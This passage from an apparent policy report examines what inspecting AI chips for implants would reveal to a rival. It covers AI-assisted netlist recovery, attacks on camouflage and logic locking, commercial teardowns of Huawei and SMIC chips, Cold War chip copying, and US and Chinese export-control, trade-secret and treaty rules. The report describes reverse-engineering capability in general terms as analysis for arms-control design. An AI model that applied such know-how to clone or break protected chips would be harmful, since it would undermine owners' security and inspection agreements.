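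The same researchers also tested a job closer to B's. An AI agent received a specification and a circuit of 2,072 cells with eight planted defects, and had to write tests that would expose them. GPT-6.1-sol passed in two of four valid runs starting from the layout and three of five starting from the netlist. Across both models and all versions of the task, 26 of the 29 valid runs that failed missed at least one defect. The samples are very small, and the defects were ordinary design errors rather than implants. Even so, overlooking one circuit matters more to an inspector, who may have missed the implant, than to a rival, who can use a mostly correct reading of the design.

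A rival can also learn about a chip without images. Gou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChiProgramBench*, let AI agents send signals to the pins of 18 simulated circuits, ranging from 3,700 to 648,400 cells, and asked them to build replacements. The agents passed every test in 15.7 per cent of 648 trials. Any buyer of a chip could try this, so an owner should not count everything a rival knows about the chip's behaviour as a loss from inspection.

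AI makes a given set of images more revealing than before, mainly because someone with a clean netlist can now get readable code for small blocks quickly and cheaply. However, none of these experiments started from microscope images. The netlists were free of errors, and in the layout tests the agents were given the identity of each cell. Errors from delayering and imaging would break the proofs these systems rely on, or produce RTL that correctly describes the wrong circuit.

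Old images can also reveal more as software improves. Dorschel and colleagues found more in the Bochum pictures three years after the original study, using only new software. If B keeps its photographs, A has to consider what models will be able to extract from them several years from now. The chip may be out of date by then, but its successors may still use the same ideas.

### Camouflage and locked logic

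Owners can design a chip so that images of it reveal less. A camouflaged cell looks the same under the microscope whichever of several functions it performs. For example, it may contain dummy contacts that appear to connect two layers but don't. Logic locking adds gates whose behaviour depends on a secret key stored in the chip. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The netlist recovered from images includes the gate but not the correct value of its key bit.

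Efe and colleagues tested both defences against their system. When a circuit was locked, the system recovered readable code for the locked circuit but never the original design. GPT-6.1-sol then guessed the correct key in 69 of 120 attempts, although the keys were only 8 or 16 bits long and it had no way to check its guesses. To imitate camouflage, the team gave the cell types false labels. Even for a circuit of 43 gates, 379 combinations of cell functions remained plausible after an initial round of simulation.

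Rearranging the gates without changing what the circuit does offered little protection. When Efe and colleagues disguised three circuits this way, the system succeeded in 35 of 39 runs. Zhou and colleagues also saw no clear effect from similar disguises, but their test was too small to detect a modest one.

Efe and colleagues assumed their attacker had no working chip. Camouflage and locking are weaker against a rival who also has one, because the rival can feed the same inputs to the chip and to a simulation of a guessed design, and discard the guess if the outputs differ. Gou and colleagues cite earlier work that identified hidden keys and gate functions by combining a partly known netlist with a working chip.

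These defences hinder an honest inspector for longer than they hinder a copyist. A copyist only needs a guess that works in normal use, but B has to rule out an implant, and comparing outputs will almost never set off an implant's trigger. If some cells are camouflaged, B can't tell from the pictures whether a cell does what A claims. Botero and colleagues note that a designer can deal with camouflage in its own chips by comparing them with a trusted layout, but B has no such layout.

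Locking creates a further problem because the chip's function depends on the key as well as the gates. A could show B a harmless key and load a different one into the chips it uses. B would need to verify the key in each chip, but A would be reluctant to let B read a part of the chip designed to keep secrets. To get B to accept its chips, A may have to leave camouflage and locking out of the circuits B needs to check, which would make those circuits easier to copy.

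### What images leave out, and the problem of size

In principle, a rival with good enough images of every layer could recover the complete netlist, and Efe and colleagues note that a netlist alone is enough to clone a chip. A rival with an older factory would get a larger, slower copy.

The images don't contain the comments in the RTL or the names the engineers chose, so a language model that writes readable code makes up names that fit. Zhou and colleagues list other things that are lost on the way to a layout, including the settings that let engineers generate larger or smaller versions of a block, and the instructions a programmer needs to use it. The test suites are missing too, so a rival that changes the design has to build its own tests to check whether it still works. The images also don't show which alternatives the designers tried or why they rejected them. This knowledge matters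 most for designing the next chip, and a rival would get much more of it from reading A's files and talking to its engineers than from the silicon.

The size of modern chips also protects the owner. The Paul Scherrer Institute puts the density of advanced chips at more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die of several square centimetres can hold tens of billions. An image of one square centimetre of a single layer takes up four terabytes if each pixel is 5 nanometres wide and stored as one byte, and a chip may have a dozen layers or more. If software then traces a billion connections and gets one in a million wrong, the netlist contains a thousand errors. A copyist would have to repair these errors, and an inspector could mistake any of them for an implant.

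Suppose a chip has 40 billion transistors, half of them in memory, and each logic gate uses ten. It then has two billion gates, almost 100,000 times as many as the largest circuit that Efe and colleagues recovered. At $25 for each piece of that size, one pass over the chip would cost about $2.5 million, which a state could easily afford. The harder tasks would be dividing the netlist in the right places, removing the errors and understanding how the pieces work together, and no one has published an attempt at them near this scale.

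However, the work of copying doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transistors, because AI chips contain many copies of the same processing unit, and memory is even more repetitive. A copyist can photograph and study one unit. If the unit covered four square millimetres, one microscope working at the Bochum team's pace would need about six days per layer, though the finer details of a newer chip would take longer. An inspector has to check every copy, because any of them could contain an implant.

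## Commercial teardowns and copied chips

University researchers have published little about recovering circuits from modern chips, but commercial firms routinely take current chips apart and sell the results to chip designers, process engineers and strategists. The findings these firms make public mostly cover who made a chip and how, and say much less about what its circuits do. These findings are a good guide to what a rival can already learn without the owner's consent.

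### What TechInsights found in Huawei's chips

TechInsights, a Canadian teardown firm, has studied chips from the Chinese company Huawei for years. US sanctions bar Huawei from having its chips made at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights opened several samples of the Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's main AI processors, and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. It also found parts from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, and an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor.

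In October 2024, TechInsights had traced an earlier chip, the Ascend 910B, to TSMC. Both TSMC and Huawei denied the finding, according to World Trade Scanner's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns as Tech War Escalates* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* connects the finding to a possible $1 billion fine for TSMC.

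The secret that an owner most wants to keep may be the identity of a supplier, rather than circuit design or process know-how. If State A's chips contained parts that a supplier had sold it in breach of sanctions, A would have a reason to refuse inspection even if the chips had no implant.

An inspector can also identify a part's supplier early on, sometimes with the help of an X-ray of the package. When the chip research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor in 2026, it identified Samsung memory from the type of die inside the package. In other phones, the memory package carried a part number from the Chinese firm CXMT, and X-rays gave an approximate die size consistent with what was already known about CXMT's manufacturing process.

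The phone processor was the Kirin 9030, which TechInsights had examined first. Observers had disagreed about which process Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, had used to make it. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that the chip's measurements showed it was N+3, a new process that improved on SMIC's 7-nanometre generation but was still well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

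TechInsights later went further in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which describes a reconstruction of the sequence of manufacturing steps, the dimensions of every wiring level and the complete set of masks. Most of the figures are for subscribers, but a state can easily pay for a subscription, so it doesn't need its own laboratory to get a good description of a rival's process.

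### How much of the process a teardown reveals

The most complete public figures come from SemiAnalysis's new laboratory, which competes with TechInsights. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC had made on N6, a similar process. They photographed thin slices from selected parts of both chips with a transmission electron microscope, which passes electrons through the slice and shows finer detail than an SEM. In the table below, pitch is the distance from one feature to the next identical one. Fins are the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current in this type of transistor, and the gate switches the transistor on and off.

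| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30 to 32 nm | 34 nm |
| Fin height relative to width | about 9.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

An experienced engineer can work out some of the manufacturing steps from such measurements. SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest lines in one pass, so it has to build up fine patterns in several passes. In the processor cores, the gaps between pairs of fins alternated between 78 and 88 nm, which more than one method could have produced. STEEL Team and colleagues then looked at a block of memory with a more complicated arrangement of fins. A single grid with lines 32 nm apart fitted both the cores and the memory. They concluded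 that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart, forms thin walls along both sides of each line, removes the line and repeats the process on the walls, so that each printed line becomes four.

The teardown analysts found the memory by accident. One slice meant to go through the graphics processor landed next to it, and the odd pattern confused them until an analysis of the chemical elements showed that it was memory. Teardown firms lose time this way because they work without the owner's floor plan, and an inspector who had a labelled plan would avoid the delay.

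The teardown also produced a fairly detailed account of the design at the level of whole blocks. The researchers identified the processor cores, measured each one and compared it with its predecessor. They worked out that one cache, a store of frequently used data, has four banks of 48 small memory arrays each. They also saw that the part of the chip that runs AI models had gained a core. But they could not tell from the picture of the die whether Huawei had changed the logic inside the smallest processor cores. Performance tests, which anyone who buys the phone can run, suggested that it had.

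None of this provides a manufacturing recipe, because the slices don't show machine settings. STEEL Team and colleagues caution that they took the finest measurements from a handful of slices, and that the slices don't show which of the chip's layers TSMC printed with extreme ultraviolet light. TechInsights lists the lithography for each layer of the SMIC chip, but neither firm can check its reconstruction against SMIC's files.

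The share of chips that work, called the yield, is also missing. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, a TechInsights analyst expects N+3 to have significant yield problems because SMIC packs the wires so closely. This expectation is based on how hard the process must be, not on measured yields.

From a teardown, a rival manufacturer learns that a certain combination of dimensions and patterning steps can work in a product, which may save it from trying others that don't. It still has to find settings that produce the same result on its own machines. Competitors and governments also learn how the owner's manufacturing process is likely to develop. STEEL Team and colleagues used their measurements to estimate that SMIC's next process could fit about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, and to work out which layers would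 become harder to make.

### China's listing of TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, China added TechInsights to its unreliable entity list, which bars foreign organisations from trading with China or making new investments there. The Ministry of Commerce gave a single explanation for listing TechInsights and other companies, accusing them of cooperating with Taiwan on military and technical matters, making egregious statements about China, and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not mention teardowns or Huawei.

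Press accounts linked China's blacklisting of TechInsights to its teardowns of Huawei chips. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) does so in its headline, and MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) describes the listing as a sign that Beijing wants to protect its chipmakers. Tom's Hardware notes that most of the other listed companies were in defence or aerospace, unlike TechInsights, and suggests that the firm's work on Huawei may have been the main reason it was listed.

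The press explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The listing came six days after the news about the Ascend 910C, and the complaint about helping foreign governments could also cover reports that exposed breaches of sanctions. The terms of the ban offer some support too. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, noted in October 2025 that earlier listings had mainly restricted trade and investment, whereas this one also barred Chinese organisations from sending data or sensitive information to the listed companies. However, that clause also applied to the defence firms.

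The ban did not stop the teardowns. TechInsights published its first analysis of the Kirin 9030 two months later. A government can do little to keep a chip from foreign laboratories once shops are selling it. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, gives no end date for the listing.

The ban would matter more in an agreed inspection. A laboratory would need a Chinese chip's design file to compare the chip against it, and Chinese organisations are barred from giving TechInsights sensitive information while it is on the list. One of the firms best equipped for the work is therefore unavailable unless Beijing makes an exception. If the press is right about the motive, the episode also shows that a state can resent what outsiders learn from a product anyone can buy.

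### Soviet and East German copies

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and East Germany had strong reasons to copy Western processors and could obtain samples. Those chips were also far simpler than modern ones.

According to *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor* (Yakovlev, 2021), an article on a website for chip collectors, a design bureau in Kiev began to copy the Intel 8080 in August 1976, two years after Intel's chip went on sale. The bureau had its first prototypes in 1977 or 1978. The Soviet chip ran at 2 megahertz, and the family stayed in production for many years. Yakovlev says that some blocks resembled Intel's, but the layout and the positions of the connections at the edge of the die were clearly different, so the chip was not a layer-by-layer copy.

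The CIA similarly judged in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) that Soviet engineers had modeled many and probably most of their microprocessors on American products, adapting the designs to their own factories instead of copying them exactly. They had little choice, because a layout depends on what a particular factory can print. Anyone copying a TSMC chip from images today would face the same problem unless they could have the chip made by TSMC or on a very similar process.

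The Zilog Z80, another popular American processor, contained traps, an early form of camouflage meant to mislead anyone copying the die. According to CPU Shack (2021), the same collectors' website, Soviet engineers could at first find the traps only by probing individual circuit elements. Once they understood how the traps worked, they developed a way to detect them and went on to make a fully functional equivalent with a different layout.

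The Soviet copy of the Z80 and an East German copy, the U880, differed from the American original in exactly the same way in some undocumented behaviour, so one copy may have drawn on the other. If so, an owner who lets one state inspect a chip also has to consider whether that state will share what it learns with its allies.

American companies knew about this. According to the Computer History Museum's *VAX Russian clone documents*, US agents told staff involved with VAX computers that the Soviet military was using a diverted machine. The agents passed on a Russian slogan that they translated as "When You Care Enough to Steal the Very Best". The designers engraved the slogan on a later VAX chip, in the strip between dies.

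Copying gave the Soviet Union working processors within a few years, but it did not let the country catch up. The CIA estimated that Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind American ones and expected the gap to widen. Its chart shows Soviet counterparts following various American chips by four to seven years. Yakovlev writes that the Soviet industry reproduced the 8080 and the later 8086, but could not produce equivalents of the much more complex 80286 and 80386.

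Manufacturing was a large part of the difficulty. The CIA noted that Soviet designers often spread a processor across several chips because their factories struggled to make everything on one. Companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. A sample chip could not give Soviet factories the experience of high-volume production, which American manufacturers said had taught them a lot by quickly exposing the steps that spoiled chips.

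Yakovlev thinks copying itself did harm. He calls the decision to clone IBM's large computers a tragedy and argues that copying makes sense only as a stage of learning. Another CIA assessment partly supports him. It put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It forecast that, after committing itself to IBM's architecture, the bloc would be using machines in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

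That was a forecast, and the 1985 report lists many other causes of the Soviet lag, including rigid planning, production quotas and secrecy between institutes. A Soviet Union that had designed everything itself might have done no better. The evidence is much clearer that having the original chip did not enable Soviet engineers to manufacture it as well or as cheaply, or to design its successor.

### Stolen files and people who know the process

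A rival can also steal design files, buy a whole factory or hire people who know how to run one. The CIA thought that complete production facilities or detailed know-how from the West or Japan would let the Soviets narrow a particular gap, at least for a while, but it did not expect samples alone to do so.

Even a factory with full instructions did not guarantee success. A Japanese company built a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory, and supplied enough documentation for the Soviets to build more plants like it. It handed over the plant in December 1976, the year it stopped making the product itself. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than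 the Japanese equipment.

East German spying seems to have been more successful. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that informants in the West sent to East Germany between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that, without it, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a small number of valuable items, and it was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level.

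The effect in electronics appears to have been especially large. ITIF (2020), a US think tank, cites an earlier version of the study that attributed a 41 per cent rise in the industry's productivity to espionage. But East Germany never made up for its late start in microelectronics, despite enormous spending, and the spying displaced some of its own research and development. These figures cover all kinds of secret information, so they don't isolate the value of chip designs.

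The finding about a few valuable items gives an owner reason to worry less about how many photographs an inspector takes and more about particular documents. The other finding suggests that an inspection harms A most when B's industry is only slightly behind, because B can then use what it learns. B gains less if it lacks the machines to make anything similar.

Recent thefts have involved both design files and manufacturing knowledge. In 2020, AMD disclosed that someone had stolen files on its current and future graphics chips and posted some online, though it said the stolen files were not central to its competitiveness or security. In 2022, Nvidia confirmed that hackers had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information. Neither theft is publicly known to have led to a copied chip, but a competitor with stolen design files does not have to recover the circuit from images.

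Process secrets tend to leak through employees. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. That December, South Korean prosecutors alleged that a former Samsung employee who went to CXMT had copied details of hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Notes like these can contain manufacturing settings that teardown laboratories cannot get from a finished chip.

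Companies also share process know-how openly when they want another factory to succeed. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. Hua Hong could have bought a phone and a teardown report, but a licence can bring instructions and help from engineers, which no teardown supplies. Hua Hong presumably also wants the right to use the process.

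### What an agreed inspection adds

If a chip is already on sale, B can buy as many as it likes, slice them, strip them and photograph every layer. Letting B do the same to chips from A's data centres therefore reveals little about the design that B could not already learn. It may save B some money, and it spares B the trouble of finding samples.

B still can't skip the inspection and rely on chips from a shop, because A could sell clean chips and run altered ones in its own data centres. B has to take its samples from the chips that matter to the agreement. If those are the same as the ones on sale, A loses very little by handing them over.

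The samples themselves could add one thing to what teardowns reveal, which is better evidence of how tightly the foundry controls its process. A teardown firm measures a few chips, while an inspector might examine dozens and measure the small differences between them. B could not calculate the yield, because it would not see the chips that failed, but it could estimate it better than a teardown firm can. A could limit what B learns by giving it fewer samples or by not allowing precise measurements.

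Most of the extra loss comes from what A provides with the chip, such as a full layout file, a labelled floor plan or answers from its engineers. A rival who buys the chip gets none of these, so disclosing them harms A almost as much as if the chip were not on sale.

If A makes a chip only for its own data centres, or export controls keep the chip out of B's hands, the inspection may give B its first sample. B could quickly learn the materials, dimensions and floor plan, and with much more work perhaps the netlist. A restricted chip isn't necessarily secret, though. TechInsights obtained several samples of the Ascend 910C, and Huawei ended up with TSMC dies that sanctions should have kept from it. If B already has samples, the inspection reveals little more than it would for a chip on open sale.

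If a rival inspects an unreleased chip, A loses the time between the inspection and the launch. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports that Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026. The chip stacks two layers of circuits and links them vertically. Huawei had already described the general idea, but until the launch rivals could not cut a chip open to see how the company had joined the layers. An inspection a year before the launch would have given them a year's head start.

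The value of that head start depends on how long B would need to make use of it. The engineers in Kiev needed a year or two to produce prototypes of a very simple processor, and a modern chip takes longer. If A plans to sell its chip within a few months, waiting until then to allow a physical inspection would remove most of the loss. If A never plans to sell it, B keeps the advantage until the design is out of date, so A has good reason to insist on a narrower inspection from the beginning.

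## Export controls and trade secret law

Even if two governments agree on an inspection, the company that owns the chip's secrets still has to obey export law. Its government may have to grant a licence or change the rules before inspectors can open a design file. Trade secret law also limits what a rival may do with the chip and anything learned from it.

### When looking counts as exporting

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most American goods and know-how that are not purely military. The April 2026 text of the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* counts a foreign person's inspection as a release if it reveals technology or source code. Explaining the technology to that person, in speech or writing, is also a release.

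Export controls define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the US Defense Department's technology security agency, lists forms it can take, including photographs, computer-aided design files and information revealed through visual inspection. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from an American national laboratory, counts design as part of development, and manufacture, assembly and testing as part of production. A chip's RTL, netlist and layout are therefore development technology, and process know-how is production technology.

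A release to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and is known as a deemed export. A release to a foreigner in a third country is treated the same way and is called a deemed reexport. Moving an inspection from Beijing to California or Geneva therefore changes a Chinese inspector's legal position less than one might expect.

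Under the Export Administration Regulations, a foreigner's inspection of an item counts as a release only if it reveals controlled technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) dropped an older phrase about foreigners visually inspecting American equipment, because someone can see a machine without learning how to make it. A brief look may reveal nothing, and unused access is not a release. One commenter objected to the phrase "information gleaned through visual inspection" because what people glean depends on their ability, which can't be measured, and the agency changed "gleaned" to "revealed".

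That change works well for a visitor walking past a machine, but less well for images of a chip. A diplomat would learn little from a picture of the wiring, an engineer would learn more, and better software might recover still more a few years later. The rule doesn't settle whether a picture reveals only what the viewer understood at the time. An owner would have a stronger legal position if the inspector saw the picture briefly on a screen than if they took a copy home.

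Not all technology needs a licence. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* quotes the rule that controls apply to technology "required" for an item on the control list. In the 2016 rulemaking, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "required" technology is technology peculiarly responsible for the characteristics that bring the item under control. The United States controls AI chips for their processing performance. The layout of the arithmetic units contributes to that performance, but an owner could argue that the layout of the root of trust does not. If that is right, inspecting only the security circuits would release much less controlled technology than inspecting the whole chip. The argument seems to be untested, and encryption technology has its own entries on the list.

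### Licences for advanced chips

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The June 2026 text of *Regional stability*, in the official online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or the technology for them, anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule behind this worldwide requirement and would not enforce it in the meantime. The older licence requirement for China does not depend on that rule.

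The table below draws on that text and on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). A presumption of denial means officials normally refuse a licence.

| Item | Sending it to China | Showing it to a Chinese citizen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI chips | Case-by-case review below certain limits; otherwise a presumption of denial | No licence unless the inspection reveals technology |
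| Technology to develop or produce those chips | Presumption of denial | Exempt from this licence rule |
| Process technology for gate-all-around transistors, the type introduced around 2022 | Presumption of denial | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| SEMs designed to photograph chips | Presumption of denial | Licence needed to reveal how to develop or produce the microscope |
| Software that rebuilds a layout or netlist from SEM images | Presumption of denial | Licence needed for the source code, but not to let the person run the program |

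The case-by-case policy applies to chips that score below 21,000 on the regulations' measure of total processing performance and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It covers only the goods themselves, so China could lawfully buy an American chip and still have little chance of getting a licence for the layout file it would need to check that chip.

The exemption in the table's second row covers deemed exports and deemed reexports of AI chip technology, so an American company can generally let a Chinese engineer see such technology in California without this licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security set out rules for related technology in 2024, it reasoned that American companies need foreign experts and already protect their secrets by vetting employees, limiting access and using confidentiality agreements. That reasoning hardly applies to an inspector who works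 for a rival state. But the exemption isn't limited to employees, whereas a neighbouring exemption for AI model weights is. This supports reading the exemption literally, in which case it could cover inspectors too.

The rule for gate-all-around transistors has no such gap for Chinese citizens, except for people a company already employed in September 2024. It covers process recipes, meaning the conditions and settings for each manufacturing step, but not the layout file. An owner with a gate-all-around chip would therefore have to consider the foundry's secrets separately from its own. The rule doesn't make clear whether the dimensions and materials visible in pictures of a finished chip count as process technology.

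The controls on microscopes and software exist because both can help a rival recover a design. A laboratory in a country with matching controls can receive either without an individual licence. The software control covers programs that align several layers and rebuild the layout or netlist, so it doesn't seem to cover the Bochum software, which compared one layer with a file and listed the mismatches. B would want to read the source code of any program used to clear A's chips, and publishing that code would avoid the licence problem. Export law therefore gives both sides a reason to choose a narrow, published program.

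### Information that is already public

Technology falls outside the regulations once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. Publication routes include open conferences, websites, libraries and subscriptions that anyone can buy. The regulations therefore don't stop a Chinese inspector from reading measurements that a teardown laboratory posts online. The status of a paid teardown report is less certain, because a ban on sharing it would seem to take it outside this exception.

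Selling a chip is not on the list of ways to publish its design. The list gives only examples, so a lawyer could argue that open sale also counts, since anyone can buy the chip and learn what it contains. However, under a rough test that the Bureau of Industry and Security offered in 2016, technology is probably subject to the regulations if its holder would not readily share it with competitors. By that test, a floor plan from a sales presentation would be free to share, but a plan showing where the chip stores its keys probably would not be.

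The regulations also require authorisation for any act by which a person releases technology to themselves. The agency wrote this provision with hackers and stolen passwords in mind. Read literally, it might also cover a Chinese laboratory that strips an American chip and traces its wiring, but there seems to be no public case of the agency using it against a teardown.

An owner can use the exception by publishing part of a design. If A published the RTL and layout of its root of trust, B's engineers could study them without a licence, subject to extra conditions for encryption software. A would still have to prove that the published design matched the silicon, and rivals could copy the block. The risk of copying may be acceptable if the valuable ideas are in the arithmetic units.

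### Chinese limits on disclosure

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use goods, technologies and services, along with related technical documents. It applies when a listed item leaves the country or when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreigner. Showing an American inspector a listed chip design in Shanghai could therefore need a licence, as could showing a Chinese inspector a controlled American design in California under US rules. The Chinese law also forbids people and organisations in China from sending information related to export controls abroad if this might endanger national security or national interests. That wording is broad enough for officials to use it to stop almost any disclosure about advanced chips.

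China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, also restricts the disclosure of secrets in science and technology. An organisation that needs to disclose a state secret to foreigners must get official approval and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. China can therefore legally allow an agreed inspection, but a foreign laboratory may not know in advance whether a design is secret, because detailed classification decisions often aren't public.

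Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China need approval before they give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. It is unclear whether the law would treat a treaty inspectorate as such a body, especially if its findings could lead to sanctions. Chinese criminal law also punishes anyone who unlawfully provides trade secrets to a foreign organisation. An engineer at Huawei or SMIC who told inspectors too much could therefore face prosecution, and would have good reason to say very little unless the authorities had approved each topic. Beijing can also exclude a particular laboratory, as it did when it barred Chinese organisations from giving sensitive information to TechInsights.

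### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, EU Directive 2016/943 and China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law define trade secrets in similar ways. The information must be secret and have commercial value, and its holder must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. A holder who showed RTL to an inspector without a confidentiality agreement could lose protection against other companies as well as against the inspector.

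All three systems generally let a company buy a product and work out how it was made, and teardown firms rely on rules of this kind. The American act excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The EU directive allows people to study, disassemble and test a product that is on the market, or one they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to refrain. In 2020, China's Supreme People's Court confirmed that taking apart and analysing a product obtained through public channels does not infringe a trade secret.

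These rules are harder to apply to a chip that A hands over for inspection. B didn't obtain the chip through a public channel, so the Chinese exception may not apply. Under the EU directive, B possesses the chip lawfully, but the agreement can oblige B not to look for particular secrets. The agreement therefore needs to state what B may measure, which pictures it may keep and what it may use them for.

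Contract terms can restrict ordinary buyers too. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a US appeals court enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering. But companies usually sell chips outright, and the first buyer's promise may not bind a second-hand buyer.

Under the Chinese court's rules, someone who obtains a secret improperly also cannot later claim reverse engineering as a defense for using it. If B's engineers copied part of the RTL in breach of the agreement, then bought the chip and traced the same circuit, the tracing would not excuse the copying. However, A might struggle to prove that the copying had happened.

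Existing contracts can also obstruct an inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, even when the foundry needs to know whether the chip exceeds export limits. Judging performance from such a file is also difficult. The agency decided to rely more on the manufacturing generation and the number of transistors, which companies in the supply chain can verify. These measures work for estimating a chip's performance but not for finding an implant. If the chip contains blocks from outside suppliers, A may also need each supplier's consent before showing their code to B.

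Trade secret law is a weak remedy against a state. A company can sue a competitor, but foreign governments are usually immune. The company might have a better claim against its own government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. An American chip designer could try a similar argument if the US government forced it to open its files to a rival, but no court seems to have considered such a case.

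The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 separately protects original chip layouts for ten years, and World Trade Organization rules require members, including China, to offer similar protection. The US and China both let people reproduce a layout to analyse it, and then use what they learn in an original layout of their own. Photographing a chip to look for implants should therefore be lawful under these rules, but manufacturing a copy would not be.

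In *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992), AMD offered records of its own long design effort as evidence that it had legitimately reverse engineered Brooktree's chip rather than copied it. The jury still found that AMD had copied a memory cell that filled much of the chip, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. But the law protects a chip's layout, not the idea behind it, so a rival that redrew the circuit for a different factory, as Soviet engineers did with the Intel 8080, could probably avoid liability under it.

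### How existing treaties protect secrets

Governments have faced a similar conflict in inspecting chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires inspectors to collect only the information they need and to work as unobtrusively as possible. Staff of the international inspectorate sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. States can reject proposed inspectors. These rules would suit a chip agreement fairly well, though some design ideas stay useful for longer than five years.

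A state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state can then use managed access, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, which resembles a pass-or-fail result for a chip. It can also have inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object isn't a violation. These rules have been tested only in exercises, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

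The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more practical experience. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers some design information especially sensitive, it can have inspectors examine the information on its premises instead of sending them a copy. An AI agreement could treat RTL the same way. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, lets a state restrict that access to protect commercially sensitive information, as long as the agency can still do its job.

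Uranium enrichment plants are a closer comparison, because their centrifuge designs are both commercially valuable and useful for making weapons. In the early 1980s, a group of states with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear body, on a small number of unannounced visits to the halls where the centrifuges run. Inspectors can look for suspicious changes to the pipes without learning how the centrifuges work inside. An implant in a chip is harder to find than a changed pipe because it can sit among the circuits the owner most wants to hide, and covering those circuits would leave a gap in the inspection.

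Treaties can also lead to changes in export law. *License Exceptions* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes an exception for international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. When Congress implemented that treaty, it also let companies claim damages from the US government for harm that inspectors cause. An AI agreement would need its own arrangements. The 2024 rule limits the government licence exception for the controlled microscopes and extraction software to the US government's own use, so a Chinese inspector couldn't rely on it.

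### A Chinese inspector and an American chip

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip above the US performance threshold, and TSMC manufactures it. A laboratory in a neutral country takes one of these chips from an American data centre and photographs every layer. A Chinese citizen who works as an engineer for a Chinese ministry comes to the laboratory to view the photographs.

Getting the chip to the laboratory is probably the easier part, unless the laboratory has a Chinese parent company, because officials would then presume that a licence should be denied. Showing the engineer sharp pictures of all the layers very likely reveals technology, because someone could recover the layout from them. The case is weaker for pictures of the cell layer alone, which omit the wiring. Any release would count as a deemed reexport to China, but on a literal reading it would be exempt from the licence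 rule for AI chip technology.

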